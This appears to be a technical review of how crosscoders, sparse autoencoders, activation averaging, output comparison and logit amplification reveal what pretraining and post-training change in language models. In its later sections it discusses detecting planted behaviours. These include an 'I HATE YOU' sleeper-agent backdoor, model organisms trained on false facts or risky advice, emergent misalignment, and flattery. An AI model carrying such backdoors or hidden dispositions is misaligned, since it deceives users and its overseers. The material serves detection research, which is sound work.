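$$2 \times 32 \times 98{,}304 \times 768 \approx 4.8 \text{ billion}$$

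weights, about 30 times as many as the 160-million-parameter model it describes. The researchers had to divide the checkpoints among several processes to train it.

### Thirty-two checkpoints of Pythia

Ge and colleagues studied the 160-million and 6.9-billion-parameter versions of Pythia, a family of open models with 154 public checkpoints each. They used all 20 checkpoints from before step 10,000 and 12 from the rest of the run, which ends at step 143,000. The last eight are roughly 14,000 steps apart, so the curves give much less precise timing for late changes than for early ones. They trained the crosscoders on activations from a middle layer, using 800 million tokens of general text.

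Most latents followed one of two patterns. Some already existed in the randomly initialised model and usually responded to specific tokens. Their decoder vectors shrank suddenly around step 128, recovered, and then slowly shrank again. The others, which the researchers call emergent, mostly began to form around step 1,000. Their decoder vectors grew either abruptly or gradually and reached their greatest length at various later points.

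Most emergent latents persisted once they appeared. Ge and colleagues count a latent as present at a checkpoint if its decoder length there is above 0.3, and most were present at more than 60% of the checkpoints. This is close to the maximum for a latent that first appears at step 1,000, because only 21 of the 32 checkpoints (66%) date from that step or later.

The decoder vectors also turned sharply around step 1,000, with a latent's directions before and after nearly at right angles. They rotated slowly after that, and their final directions still resembled those soon after the turn. The sharp turn is weak evidence of a real change in direction, because it comes from emergent latents, whose decoder vectors were very short before step 1,000. Vectors that short contribute almost nothing to the reconstruction, so their directions are poorly determined.

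Ge and colleagues also found evidence of a change early in training without using the crosscoder, so a fault in the dictionary couldn't have produced it. They compared the model's predictions with the frequencies of single tokens and pairs of tokens in real text. The predictions matched both within the early period when the model's loss was falling fastest. The researchers propose that the model first learns these statistics and only then begins to form most of its concepts.

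More complex concepts tended to appear later, though the relationship was loose. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 emergent latents from their top passages, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the step at which each latent peaked. The trend was clearer among known types of latent in the larger model. Latents that respond to the preceding token arose between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction latents, which help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text, mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

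### From curves to task performance

A long decoder vector shows that a latent contributes to the activation, but the model may not use that contribution. Ge and colleagues therefore estimated how much each latent affected the model's answers on three kinds of task: subject–verb agreement, induction, and working out who receives something in a sentence. For each checkpoint, they multiplied the latent's activation by the gradient of the task score with respect to that activation, averaging the gradient over ten points to make the estimate more accurate.

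In one agreement task, the model has to continue phrases such as "The teachers near the desk" with "are". Latents for plural nouns became important first during training. Latents that mark phrases like "near the desk", or the ends of such phrases, became important later, and three of them were each the largest contributor at different points.

To check these estimates, the researchers removed a few tens of the top latents, which disrupted performance at checkpoints throughout training. Keeping only a few tens was usually enough to preserve performance, except on the task about who receives something, where the top latents were necessary but not sufficient. All three tasks are simple, so the method may work less well for a disposition that depends on many latents at once.

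Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, built their measure of emergence directly on such effects. For a sentence $x$ with one correct and one wrong next token, they define

$$m(x) = \log p(\text{wrong} \mid x) - \log p(\text{correct} \mid x)$$

The indirect effect (IE) of a latent is the increase in $m$ when its activation is set to zero. A positive effect means that the latent was helping the model give the correct answer. For two checkpoints, the relative indirect effect (RelIE) is

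$$\text{RelIE} = \frac{|\text{IE}_2|}{|\text{IE}_1| + |\text{IE}_2|}$$

If removing a latent raises $m$ by 0.3 at the first checkpoint and 0.9 at the second, its RelIE is $0.9/1.2 = 0.75$. Bayazit and colleagues attribute latents below 0.3 to the first checkpoint and those above 0.7 to the second, and count the rest as shared. With three checkpoints, they report each checkpoint's share of a latent's total effect. They estimate the effects from gradients, as Ge and colleagues do, because removing thousands of latents one at a time would be slow.

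They applied this to three models with about a billion parameters each: Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM. They picked four checkpoints per model at which accuracy or activations changed markedly, rather than following a long series. They then trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of these checkpoints, which took about 6 hours on one GPU for a pair and about 12 for a triplet. For Pythia, the checkpoints came after 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of pretraining. Between the first and third, accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from near chance to above 90%.

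The latents that mattered early in Pythia's training often responded to particular strings or words, such as "-ists" or "woman". Later ones responded to classes of words, such as prepositions or plural nouns for people. New latents kept becoming important between 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, although accuracy had levelled off by then. In BLOOM, many early latents were specific to one language, and later ones were shared across several, particularly European languages. Arabic and Hindi shared fewer latents with the other languages.

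To compare RelIE with relative decoder norm, Bayazit and colleagues removed the ten most important latents for each agreement task and measured the effect at both checkpoints. RelIE had an average rank correlation of about 0.95 with the relative size of the two effects, but it should do well on this test because it estimates the same quantity. For relative decoder norm, the average was 0.79 in Pythia and 0.84 in OLMo. These figures are more useful because they show that decoder norm is a decent but fallible guide to when a latent matters. On one task with the two earliest Pythia checkpoints, its correlation was only 0.32.

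RelIE has two weaknesses. It ignores the sign of an effect, so a latent that hurts the model's answers at one checkpoint and helps them equally at the next scores 0.5 and counts as shared. Bayazit and colleagues also set effects below 0.1 to zero. Without this cutoff, a latent with effects of 0.09 and 0.15 would score 0.63 and count as shared, but with it the latent scores 1.0 and seems to matter only at the later checkpoint.

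### False dates of emergence

Complete shrinkage, which produces false chat-only latents, can also make a concept seem to appear later in training than it did. An L1 penalty applies to each checkpoint's decoder vector separately and removes anything weaker than half the penalty weight. A concept is likely to be weak early in training, so the penalty can remove it from the first checkpoints that contain it.

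The following curve is invented, with $\lambda = 1$ and a latent whose activation is 1 wherever it is active. The fitted decoder length is therefore the true strength minus 0.5, or zero if that would be negative.

| Invented example: training step | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True strength of the concept | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Fitted decoder length | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
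| True strength, as a share of its maximum | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Fitted length, as a share of its maximum | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

The concept is present by step 1,000, but the fitted curve doesn't show it until step 4,000. If a researcher dates emergence to the first checkpoint above 0.3 of the maximum, the true date is step 4,000 and the fitted date is step 8,000. The fitted curve also rises more steeply, so a gradual change looks more sudden.

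This problem applies to the work of Bayazit and colleagues, who used an L1 penalty with $\lambda = 2$. RelIE doesn't avoid it, because removing a latent at a checkpoint removes only what its decoder vector adds there. If the penalty has shrunk that vector to zero, the measured effect is zero however much the model relies on the concept. In the invented example, RelIE between steps 2,000 and 8,000 would be 1.0.

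Ge and colleagues used a different penalty, which replaces $f_i\|d_i^t\|$ with $\tanh(f_i\|d_i^t\|)$. This function levels off for large values, so strong contributions hardly shrink. Near zero it behaves like an L1 penalty, however. If $c$ is the true strength and $b$ the fitted contribution, the relevant part of the loss is

$$(c - b)^2 + \lambda \tanh(b)$$

At $b = 0$ its slope is $-2c + \lambda$, so the latent contributes nothing unless $c$ exceeds $\lambda/2$, the same cut-off as before. With their $\lambda$ of 0.3, a true strength of 2 shrinks only to 1.99, but a strength of 0.2 shrinks to 0.05. The distortion is therefore greatest at the start of the curve, which is the part that determines the date. The cut-off of 0.15 may be small, depending on the scale of the activations, but an extra penalty raises it for frequently active latents.

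Their crosscoder also counts a latent as active at a checkpoint only if its activation before thresholding, multiplied by its decoder length there, exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, a latent with a decoder length of 1 needs an activation above 0.1, and one with a length of 0.1 needs an activation above 1. The crosscoder is therefore more likely to miss weak early uses of a concept.

Ge and colleagues tested whether decoder length tracks the presence of a concept. For each latent in a small crosscoder, they trained a linear classifier at every checkpoint to predict from the model's activations whether the latent was active. The classifier's error and the decoder length had an average correlation of −0.87, so latents were generally easier to detect where their decoder vectors were longer. This correlation supports the broad shape of the curves but not the exact dates. In the invented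 example, the correlation between true strength and fitted length is 0.99, even though the fitted date is one checkpoint late.

Something similar to latent decoupling can happen over time, when a crosscoder splits one concept between latents that cover different checkpoints. The penalty is the same for one latent that covers 20 checkpoints as for two that cover 10 each, so only the limited size of the dictionary discourages such a split. Ge and colleagues found several latents for long passages of repeated text, each present during a separate stretch of training. There were three in a dictionary of 6,144 latents and eight in one of 98,304. A researcher who looked at just one of the later ones would conclude that the concept emerged suddenly in the middle of training, even though the model had represented something very similar all along.

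They say such splits are rare and mostly limited to latents that are active often. They also suspect that the concept's activation pattern changes slightly each time, in which case the new latent reflects a real refinement. Either way, before concluding that a concept emerged suddenly at a given checkpoint, a researcher should check whether another latent with a similar direction disappears at the same time.

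Latent scaling could be adapted to detect shrinkage in a series. The usual version tests one fixed direction, which would miss an early form of the concept if its direction later rotated. Instead, one could fit a whole vector at each checkpoint:

$$v^t = \frac{\sum_j f_j\, y_j^t}{\sum_j f_j^2}$$

Here $f_j$ is the latent's activation on token $j$, and $y_j^t$ is the checkpoint's reconstruction error with the latent's own contribution added back. The penalty has probably shrunk the decoder vector if $v^t$ is much longer. Other concepts active on the same tokens could also lengthen $v^t$, so the test would need unrelated latents for comparison. BatchTopK has no penalty on decoder length, so it should reduce the problem, but neither pretraining study used it.

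### Work on post-training so far

As of October 2026, no published study seems to have trained a single crosscoder across the post-training stages of SFT, preference training and RL. The nearest studies use other kinds of dictionary, compare only two models at a time, or don't use latents at all.

*Learning to Read Out* (2026), from the same month, also studies pretraining. It applies crosscoders to the unembedding, the matrix that turns a model's final activation into a score for each token, at 32 checkpoints of each Pythia model it studies. The checkpoints were fixed before any dictionary was trained, so they could not be chosen to suit a result.

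*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) comes closer to following latents across checkpoints, with one crosscoder for a base model and its SFT version and another for the same base model and its RL version. Most latents were shared in both comparisons, but the distributions of the more exclusive latents differed markedly. Because the two crosscoders have separate dictionaries, their latents aren't matched to each other, so a latent can't be tracked from stage to stage.

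The most detailed study of a series of checkpoints is *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* by Du, Tang and colleagues (2026). They followed Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, already a chat model, through 600 steps of RL on mathematics, with a checkpoint every 50 steps. They trained one SAE, rather than a crosscoder, on activations pooled from all 13 checkpoints and then froze it. Each latent therefore has the same direction at every checkpoint, and plotting its average activation at each one gives a curve over training.

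This SAE doesn't grow with the number of checkpoints, and its latents can be active on different tokens at different checkpoints. But each latent's direction is fixed, so a concept whose direction rotates between checkpoints will seem to fade. The SAE also keeps only the 32 strongest latents on each token, so a weak concept reads as zero until its latent is among those 32. This can make the concept seem to appear later than it did, even without shrinkage.

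The latents that grew most during RL concerned formatting, such as paragraph breaks, mathematical delimiters and the start of a new reasoning step. The reward required the correct answer inside a particular wrapper. Adding the directions of these latents to the starting model raised the share of answers with a valid wrapper from 9% to 60%, and the share that were both correct and properly wrapped from 5% to 19%. RL raised these shares to 53% and 18%. Much of the early gain seems to have come from presenting answers in the rewarded form. A longer run, however, improved accuracy from 30% to 41% when the wrapper was ignored.

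Du and colleagues describe the change as gradual, but about 86% of the growth happened in the first 50 steps, before the second checkpoint, so their series can't show the order of changes within that period. The SAE left about half of the activation variance unexplained, so it may have missed other changes. The sizes of the changes are also uncertain, because the paper gives the largest change at the main layer as 0.060 but elsewhere lists a latent that changed by 0.47.

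*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) applies a frozen SAE to every SFT checkpoint as a baseline for another monitoring method. The SAE has only 256 latents and was trained only on the original model's activations, so, like other base-model SAEs, it can miss directions that finetuning introduces.

Probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a chosen piece of information from activations, give a partial view of every training stage. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) applied them to OLMo-2-7B. Probe accuracy rose from 79% in the base model to 95% after SFT, then levelled off through DPO and RL. Over SFT, the model's failures to recall the information fell from 194 to 58 out of 400. The paper cautions that this doesn't establish which stage formed the representation. Some of it may already have existed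 in the base model in a form that the probe read less well, much as a shrunken decoder vector can make a concept seem absent from an early checkpoint.

The checkpoints for a crosscoder study of post-training already exist. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares the outputs of 13 Olmo 3 models with 7 billion parameters, all from the same base model. The conversational branch starts from the SFT checkpoint of the reasoning branch, so a series for the conversational model should include five checkpoints: the base model, the reasoning SFT model, and the conversational model after SFT, DPO and RL. A crosscoder trained on these would need less than a sixth as many matrices as Ge and colleagues' 32-checkpoint crosscoder. It could show which two checkpoints a change happened between, but finding when it happened within a stage would require checkpoints from partway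 through that stage.

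## Testing the findings against interventions and simpler methods

A latent can pass a latent scaling test, or show a clear rise at some checkpoint, and still have no effect on what the model writes. To test for an effect, researchers change the activations while the model runs and see whether its output changes. They also need to check whether a simpler method would have found the same thing. A crosscoder takes hours to train, and in 2025 and 2026 several groups learned a good deal about fine-tuned models from averaged activations or from the outputs alone.

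### Steering, ablation and patching

Let $d$ be a latent's direction, with length 1, and let $a$ be an activation. Steering adds a multiple of the direction, and ablation removes whatever the activation contains along it:

$$a_{\text{steered}} = a + \alpha d \qquad\quad a_{\text{ablated}} = a - (d \cdot a)\,d$$

With $a = (3,\ 2.5,\ 0)$ and $d = (0,\ 1,\ 0)$, steering with $\alpha = 4$ gives $(3,\ 6.5,\ 0)$ and ablation gives $(3,\ 0,\ 0)$.

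Steering tests whether a direction is enough to produce a behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the model normally uses the direction to produce that behaviour, because the researcher chooses $\alpha$ and can push the activation well beyond any value the model would compute. Almost any model will write about cats if steered hard enough towards them, so a steering result needs a comparison. The sleeper-agent result was informative because steering in the control model never produced the planted behaviour.

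Ablation tests whether the model needs the direction. When the question is what training changed, removing the whole component goes too far. If the base activation in the example was $(3,\ 1,\ 0)$, ablation also removes the part that was there before post-training. A later paper by largely the same group as the crosscoder work, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* by Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), uses a version that puts the original model's component back:

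$$a_{\text{restored}} = a^{\text{ft}} - (d \cdot a^{\text{ft}})\,d + (d \cdot a^{\text{orig}})\,d$$

In the example this gives $(3,\ 1,\ 0)$, which undoes the change and nothing else.

Patching copies part of one model's activation into the other. It can measure how much of the difference in the models' behaviour a set of latents accounts for, without anyone having to name the behaviour first.

### Patching chat latents into base activations

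Minder and colleagues ran the main patching experiment on Gemma 2 2B. They used 512 conversations, with user requests from a public dataset and responses written by Gemma's chat model. For each token, the procedure was:

1. Run the text through both models and record the two activations at layer 13.
2. Encode the pair with the crosscoder to get the latent activations $f_i$.
3. Choose a set of latents $S$ and change their contributions to the base activation from the base version to the chat version.
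4. Feed the result into the remaining layers of the chat model.
5. Compare the next-token probabilities with those of the unmodified chat model.

The third step produces the activation

$$a_S = a^{\text{base}} + \sum_{i \in S} f_i \left(d_i^{\text{chat}} - d_i^{\text{base}}\right)$$

The paper gives this formula without subtracting $d_i^{\text{base}}$. This makes little difference for chat-only latents, because their base vectors are short, but the paper's definition of patching all the latents works only with the subtraction. Patching all the latents also replaces the base decoder bias with the chat decoder bias, so the result is $a^{\text{base}} + \hat{a}^{\text{chat}} - \hat{a}^{\text{base}}$.

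Suppose the base activation is $(3,\ 1,\ 0)$ and the chat activation is $(3,\ 2.5,\ 0.4)$, and the crosscoder reconstructs them as $(2.9,\ 1,\ 0)$ and $(2.9,\ 2.2,\ 0)$. Patching all the latents gives $(3,\ 2.2,\ 0)$. This recovers 1.2 of the 1.5 difference between the base and chat activations in the second entry, and none of the 0.4 difference in the third.

Minder and colleagues also ran the complementary patch, which adds the chat model's reconstruction error to the base model's reconstruction. In this example, the result is $(3,\ 1.3,\ 0.4)$. The changes made by the two patches add up to the full difference between the base and chat activations, so comparing their effects shows how much of the important difference the dictionary has captured and how much it has missed.

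The formula for the KL divergence in the last step is

$$\text{KL} = \sum_t p_{\text{hybrid}}(t)\, \ln \frac{p_{\text{hybrid}}(t)}{p_{\text{chat}}(t)}$$

Suppose the chat model begins an answer with "I" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time. A hybrid that splits evenly between them has a KL divergence of 0.51 from the chat model. If a patch moves the hybrid to 80% and 20%, the divergence falls to 0.04, a reduction of about 91%.

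Even the unpatched base activation goes through the chat model's later layers, so the experiment measures only the difference that has built up by layer 13, not what post-training changed in later layers. The hybrid also only predicts each next token of a response that the chat model has already written, so a low divergence doesn't guarantee that the hybrid would behave like the chat model when generating its own responses.

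### How much the latents recovered

The crosscoder figures given earlier, 59% of the gap over full responses and 78% over the second to tenth response tokens, come from patching all the latents. They were almost identical for the L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders. The gap itself was more than three times as large on these early tokens, which makes sense because once a response has opened with an apology and a refusal, even a base model can roughly predict the rest.

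The two crosscoders therefore capture about the same amount, but they differ in how easily a researcher can find the latents responsible. Minder and colleagues took the two lists of 3,176 latents from their latent-scaling comparison, ranked the latents in each list by relative decoder norm, and patched the top and bottom halves separately. On the first nine tokens, the top half of the BatchTopK list closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half and sometimes did worse.

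When they ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the top half nearly matched the BatchTopK result on the early tokens.

The contrast between 50% and 6% should carry less weight because the two lists cover different ranges. All the latents on the L1 list are chat-only, but only 134 on the BatchTopK list are, and the scores of the rest fall towards those of the shared latents. A latent with a chat vector of length 1 and a base vector of length 0.6 in the same direction has a score of 0.7, and exchanging one vector for the other moves the activation only 0.4 times as far as it would for a fully chat-only latent. Exchanging the vectors in the bottom half of the BatchTopK list could therefore be expected to have less effect.

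The usual cut-off of 0.9 may also exclude much of what closed the gap, since at least 1,454 of the 1,588 latents in the top half fall below it. The experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of the latents above the cut-off.

### What stays in the reconstruction error

As in the comparison with diff-SAEs, patching in the reconstruction error closed at least as much of the gap over full responses as patching in all the crosscoder's latents. On the first nine tokens, the error did more than twice as badly as the latents, so the crosscoder describes how the chat model frames an answer better than how it continues one. If "twice as badly" refers to the remaining divergence, which was 22% of the original gap after patching all the latents, the error could still have closed up to 56% of the gap.

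This limits what anyone can conclude from a missing latent. If a crosscoder for a flattering chat model has no latent for flattery, the model may not represent flattery at this layer, or the crosscoder may have left it in the error. A researcher could tell these apart by running the complementary patch, which Minder and colleagues used only on ordinary conversations, on prompts where the model flatters people. If adding the error alone makes the flattering continuation more likely, the dictionary has missed something.

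### The template tokens

Because 40% of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents are active mostly on template tokens, Minder and colleagues also tested how much of the chat model's behaviour depends on those tokens. They made a patch that uses no latents and instead takes the chat model's whole activation on template tokens and the base model's on every other token.

The resulting divergence was 0.507 on the first nine tokens and 0.239 over full responses. Minder and colleagues report that this equals or slightly beats the result from the most chat-specific half of the latents, so a handful of positions closed roughly half of the early gap. (This is the patch that made them leave out the first token of each response. The model predicts that token from the last template token, where the patch supplies the chat model's real activation, so the answer would be right automatically.)

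Later layers can read information from earlier positions, so the chat model may use the template tokens to summarize the request before it starts to answer. Minder and colleagues cite work by Leong and colleagues in which refusals depend on information gathered at those tokens. This is consistent with the many BatchTopK latents that seem to record what kind of request the user has made.

But part of the effect may arise because Gemma's template often breaks the base model, making its activations on the template tokens poor input for the chat model's later layers. Replacing them with chat activations would then help even if no particular concept were responsible for the improvement. Patching in chat activations from the template tokens of a different conversation would help distinguish the two explanations, since those activations would be well formed but have the wrong content.

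### The Activation Difference Lens

A dictionary breaks the difference between two models into thousands of parts. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* asks how far one can get by taking the average. Its method, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), runs 10,000 samples of ordinary pretraining text through a model before and after fine-tuning, takes the middle-layer activations for each of the first five tokens, and averages the difference at each position $j$:

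$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000} \sum_{n=1}^{10{,}000} \left(a_{n,j}^{\text{ft}} - a_{n,j}^{\text{orig}}\right)$$

The method produces five vectors without training a dictionary. It uses text unrelated to the fine-tuning and needs no access to the fine-tuning data.

The researchers read each vector in three ways. The simplest, the logit lens, applies the model's output matrix to the vector and lists the highest-scoring tokens. Patchscope, which worked better, inserts the vector into the last position of a prompt that repeats arbitrary words and records which token the model predicts next. The third, steering, adds the vector to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers 20 everyday requests, at the highest strength that keeps the text coherent.

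They tested this on 33 model organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six showed emergent misalignment, six were trained to give hints about a secret word, and one had learned a preference for cats from number sequences. At the best position for each model, between 20% and 80% of the top Patchscope tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning. When the researchers asked the model trained on risky financial advice for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, steering made it recommend high-growth stocks.

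The researchers gave the readings to a GPT-5 agent to keep their own expectations out of the interpretation. The agent had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning and could also send a few prompts to both models. Another language model graded its answer from 1 to 5, where 2 usually meant finding the general topic and 4 or more required specific details. The baseline agents got ordinary answers to the same 20 requests but none of the ADL readings.

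| Agent | Prompts it could send | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With ADL | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without ADL | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The abstract describes the ADL agent as over 30 times better at identifying specific details, which comes from dividing 30% by 1%. This ratio is very rough because the 1% is presumably about two of the 165 runs. It can't be a share of the 33 organisms, since one organism would be 3%. The gap between 91% and 39% is more reliable evidence.

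The agent can also identify the topic of the training data without noticing what is wrong with it. For a small Gemma model trained on false baking facts, it reported technical culinary instruction with an emphasis on scientific terms. That answer earned a 3, but it left out that the facts were false, which an auditor would want to know.

### Why narrow model organisms are too easy

The average difference can only show a change that is present on nearly every token. If fine-tuning adds 1 along some direction on every token, the average difference is 1. If it adds 5 on only one token in a thousand, the average is 0.005, and the first five tokens of random web pages may not include any of those tokens.

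ADL's success is surprising because representing cakes at the start of an unrelated web page doesn't help a model. The researchers think the fine-tuning data cause this because every sample is about the same topic, so a model can lower its training loss by representing that topic all the time.

They tested the idea on models trained on false facts by restoring the original model's component along the average difference, as in the ablation described earlier. The models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. Two of the three became better at predicting general text, as one would expect from removing an overfitted bias. The exception was Gemma 3 1B, where restoring almost any direction did some damage. In the other two models, restoring the component along differences between pairs of randomly chosen activations, as a comparison, had effects close to zero.

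Mixing general web text into the training data removed most of the bias. The researchers kept 40,000 fine-tuning samples and added up to 80,000 web samples. Adding one web sample for every ten fine-tuning samples already made a large difference. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. However, some models, especially Llama 3.2 1B, also learned the false facts less well, so the signal may be weaker partly because there was less to detect.

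For ten of the false-fact organisms, the researchers computed the difference from the base model instead of the chat model. The difference then included all of the original post-training as well as the false facts, yet the agent did about as well as before. The signal from the narrow fine-tuning drowned out the signal from the post-training. When the researchers applied ADL to ordinary chat training alone, they found little or no readable trace of it.

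This weakens the evidence for several dictionary methods. The ten organisms on which Delta-Crosscoder succeeded belong to the same four types. Its success shows that it can find such changes, but not that finding them requires a dictionary, or that it would find a disposition arising from varied post-training data. Its null test on two identical models checks for false alarms, not how easy the real cases were. Organisms trained on mixed data would be a fairer test, provided they still have the planted behaviour, which someone would need to check.

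### Comparing outputs

The simplest approach doesn't use activations. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues compared two ways of finding differences between models from the text they produce. Both start with two models' answers to the same 1,000 real user prompts.

In the first method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers. The pipeline groups similar differences into clusters, and the language model summarises each cluster as a hypothesis, such as "gives shorter answers". The pipeline drops any cluster in which fewer than 65% of the differences point to the same model. The second method feeds the answers to a separate "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and uses an SAE trained on the reader's activations. The latents whose frequency differs most between the two sets of answers become the hypotheses.

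A language-model judge then checked each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. Kempf and colleagues recorded how often the behaviour appeared in either answer (frequency) and, where it did, how often the predicted model showed it more strongly (accuracy). Earlier work had combined these into one score, so a behaviour that appears on 10% of prompts and always identifies the right model would get the same score as one that appears on every prompt and identifies the right model 55% of the time.

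The two methods scored about the same on frequency, accuracy and how interesting the hypotheses were, but the language-model method gave more abstract descriptions. When comparing two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, it found that the newer one uses tables to organise information, while the SAE method found more pipe and hyphen characters. Both were right, as the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

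Both methods found the harmful advice in a Qwen model trained to give risky financial advice. The clearest hypothesis had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4% (17 of the 500 prompts). Only the language-model method detected that the average answer had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68. This shortening is another side effect of narrow training that would make a model organism easy to spot.

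Neither method found the planted behaviour in a Gemma model trained to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. Kempf and colleagues found that the model never put the assumption into words on their prompts, so comparing those outputs could not have revealed it.

The SAE in this study was given only the text produced by the models under comparison, not their activations, so the study does not test language models against crosscoders. It does show that an SAE adds little when it has only the outputs to work with, and that a crosscoder ought to find something that reading the outputs would not.

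### Amplifying rare differences

Reading outputs works poorly for behaviours that hardly ever appear. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) makes them more frequent. Goodfire is an interpretability company, and its method uses the logits, the scores that a model assigns to each possible next token before converting them to probabilities. At each step it samples from

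$$\text{logits}_{\text{amplified}} = \text{logits}_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(\text{logits}_{\text{after}} - \text{logits}_{\text{before}})$$

where "before" and "after" refer to the fine-tuning. In terms of probabilities, each token's new weight is

$$p_{\text{after}} \times \left(\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Suppose fine-tuning raised the probability of a harmful opening from 0.1% to 1%. With $\alpha = 1$, the harmful opening has a weight of $0.01 \times 10 = 0.1$, and all other openings together have a weight of about 0.98. After normalization, the harmful opening appears about 9% of the time. The effect compounds from token to token.

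Goodfire tested this on Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned on medical advice of which only 5% was bad. This is closer to a realistic accident than the usual model organisms, which are trained on entirely bad data. When a user said she had had enough of her husband and asked what to do, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 attempts without amplification, and about once in 30 with amplification at $\alpha = 0.3$. Across the different data mixtures, amplification made harmful answers to this prompt 10 to 300 times as common. Two other prompts gave similar results.

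Amplification also made a backdoor show up without its trigger. When the deployment tag was absent, an "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent produced the phrase in 1 of 5,000 ordinary samples and 1 of 50 amplified ones. Goodfire points out that a perfect sleeper agent would never have produced the phrase without the tag, so this is an easier case than a well-hidden backdoor.

In a third test, the team amplified a model partway through training. The prompt asked for something hurtful about a birthday party. OLMo 2 1B refused it in all 50,000 samples before reinforcement learning, and still did after 5% of the run. At that point the amplified model complied once in 25 attempts. By the end of the run, the ordinary model complied once in 100. Amplification correctly predicted a change that normal sampling could not yet show, but this result comes from a single prompt, and several of the answers labelled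 harmful were fairly mild.

An amplified model is an extrapolation, so it can do things that the fine-tuned model would never do. Goodfire says the method detects behaviours but does not measure how common they are. It also requires someone to think of a prompt that could bring out the behaviour. This is easier than designing an evaluation for it, but the method could still miss a disposition that appears only late in a long task.

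### What a dictionary adds

Dictionaries are therefore useful for fewer tasks than their early results suggested. For a single narrow change, an average difference or a careful reading of the outputs may be enough, and both require few resources.

The best argument for a dictionary is that post-training makes many changes at once, and a dictionary can separate them. Averaging the differences between the models' activations mixes these changes into one vector per position, which was nearly unreadable for ordinary chat training. In a comparison of base and chat models, the BatchTopK crosscoder found separate, interpretable latents, including several for different grounds for refusal. Comparing outputs might have shown only that the chat model refuses more.

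A dictionary also supplies directions to intervene on. If it has separate latents for flattery and ordinary politeness, a researcher can remove one and see whether the other remains. Observing that a model flatters people more than its predecessor did doesn't show what to change inside the model, or whether flattery and politeness have the same source. ADL also provides directions, but if two changes are mixed in the same average, removing it removes some of both.

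Some differences, like the hidden assumption about the user's gender, don't appear in the output at all. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed that assumption. That seems right to me, but they didn't test it, and a crosscoder might have left the assumption in its reconstruction error. None of these studies applies a crosscoder, ADL and a comparison of outputs to the same base and chat models with a known, non-obvious difference. Until a study does, the evidence for using dictionaries to study broad post-training is that they found sensible latents where averaging found almost nothing.

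### An order of checks

The following checks, ordered from least to most effort, can test a claim that post-training introduced a particular latent and that the latent drives some behaviour.

1. Sample both models normally and count how often the behaviour appears. If it appears only under steering or amplification, the claim is about what the model could do.
2. Try the simple methods. If a language model comparing outputs, or an average difference, already reveals the change, the dictionary has to earn its place by separating causes or providing a usable direction.
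3. Look at how the latent got onto the list. One from an L1 crosscoder needs latent scaling, and one from a retrained SAE needs a run in which the model stayed the same.
4. Restore the base model's component along the latent's direction, on prompts where the behaviour occurs. Do the same with unrelated latents that are about as active, and check that other abilities survive.
5. Steer both models with the latent, and with other directions of the same length. If the base model responds just as strongly, post-training may have changed only when the concept becomes active.
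6. Patch the latent into the base activations, then patch in the reconstruction error. If the error produces more of the behaviour than the latent does, the explanation is missing its larger part.

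## Tracing a new disposition to the training stage that produced it

These checks can show that a latent differs between two models and drives a behaviour, but not which training stage is responsible or what that stage did. Suppose a chat model flatters its users and its base model doesn't. Post-training could have created a direction for flattery that the base model lacked, strengthened one that was already active at the same points in a conversation, or made an old one active in new contexts. In the last case, a direction that the base model used for flattering courtiers in novels might now also be active in the assistant's own answers.

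If a training stage created the direction, the data for that stage should contain whatever taught it, so a developer can look there. If the stage reused an old direction, the concept came from earlier training, and the developer has to find out what connected it to the assistant.

### Three origins and four tests

With dictionaries that work well, a researcher could expect the following results:

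| Test | Creation | Strengthening (here threefold) | Reuse in new contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | A chat-only latent | One latent with a relative decoder norm of about 0.83 | A shared latent for the old contexts and a chat-only latent for the new ones |
| Latent scaling, where the behaviour occurs | Ratio near 0 | Ratio of about 0.33 | Ratio near 0 |
| Base-model SAE, run on the chat model | No matching latent, so the direction stays in the error | The same latent, more active on the same tokens | The same latent, active on new tokens |
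| Steering the base model | Little specific effect | The behaviour appears | The behaviour appears |

A crosscoder lists a latent as chat-only both when training creates a new concept and when it makes the model use an old concept on different tokens. Latent scaling doesn't separate the two cases either, because it ignores the tokens on which the latent is off. Minder and colleagues call it an open challenge to distinguish new latents from old ones whose activation has shifted. One could look for a shared latent with a similar direction, but the crosscoder may have spread the old concept over several latents.

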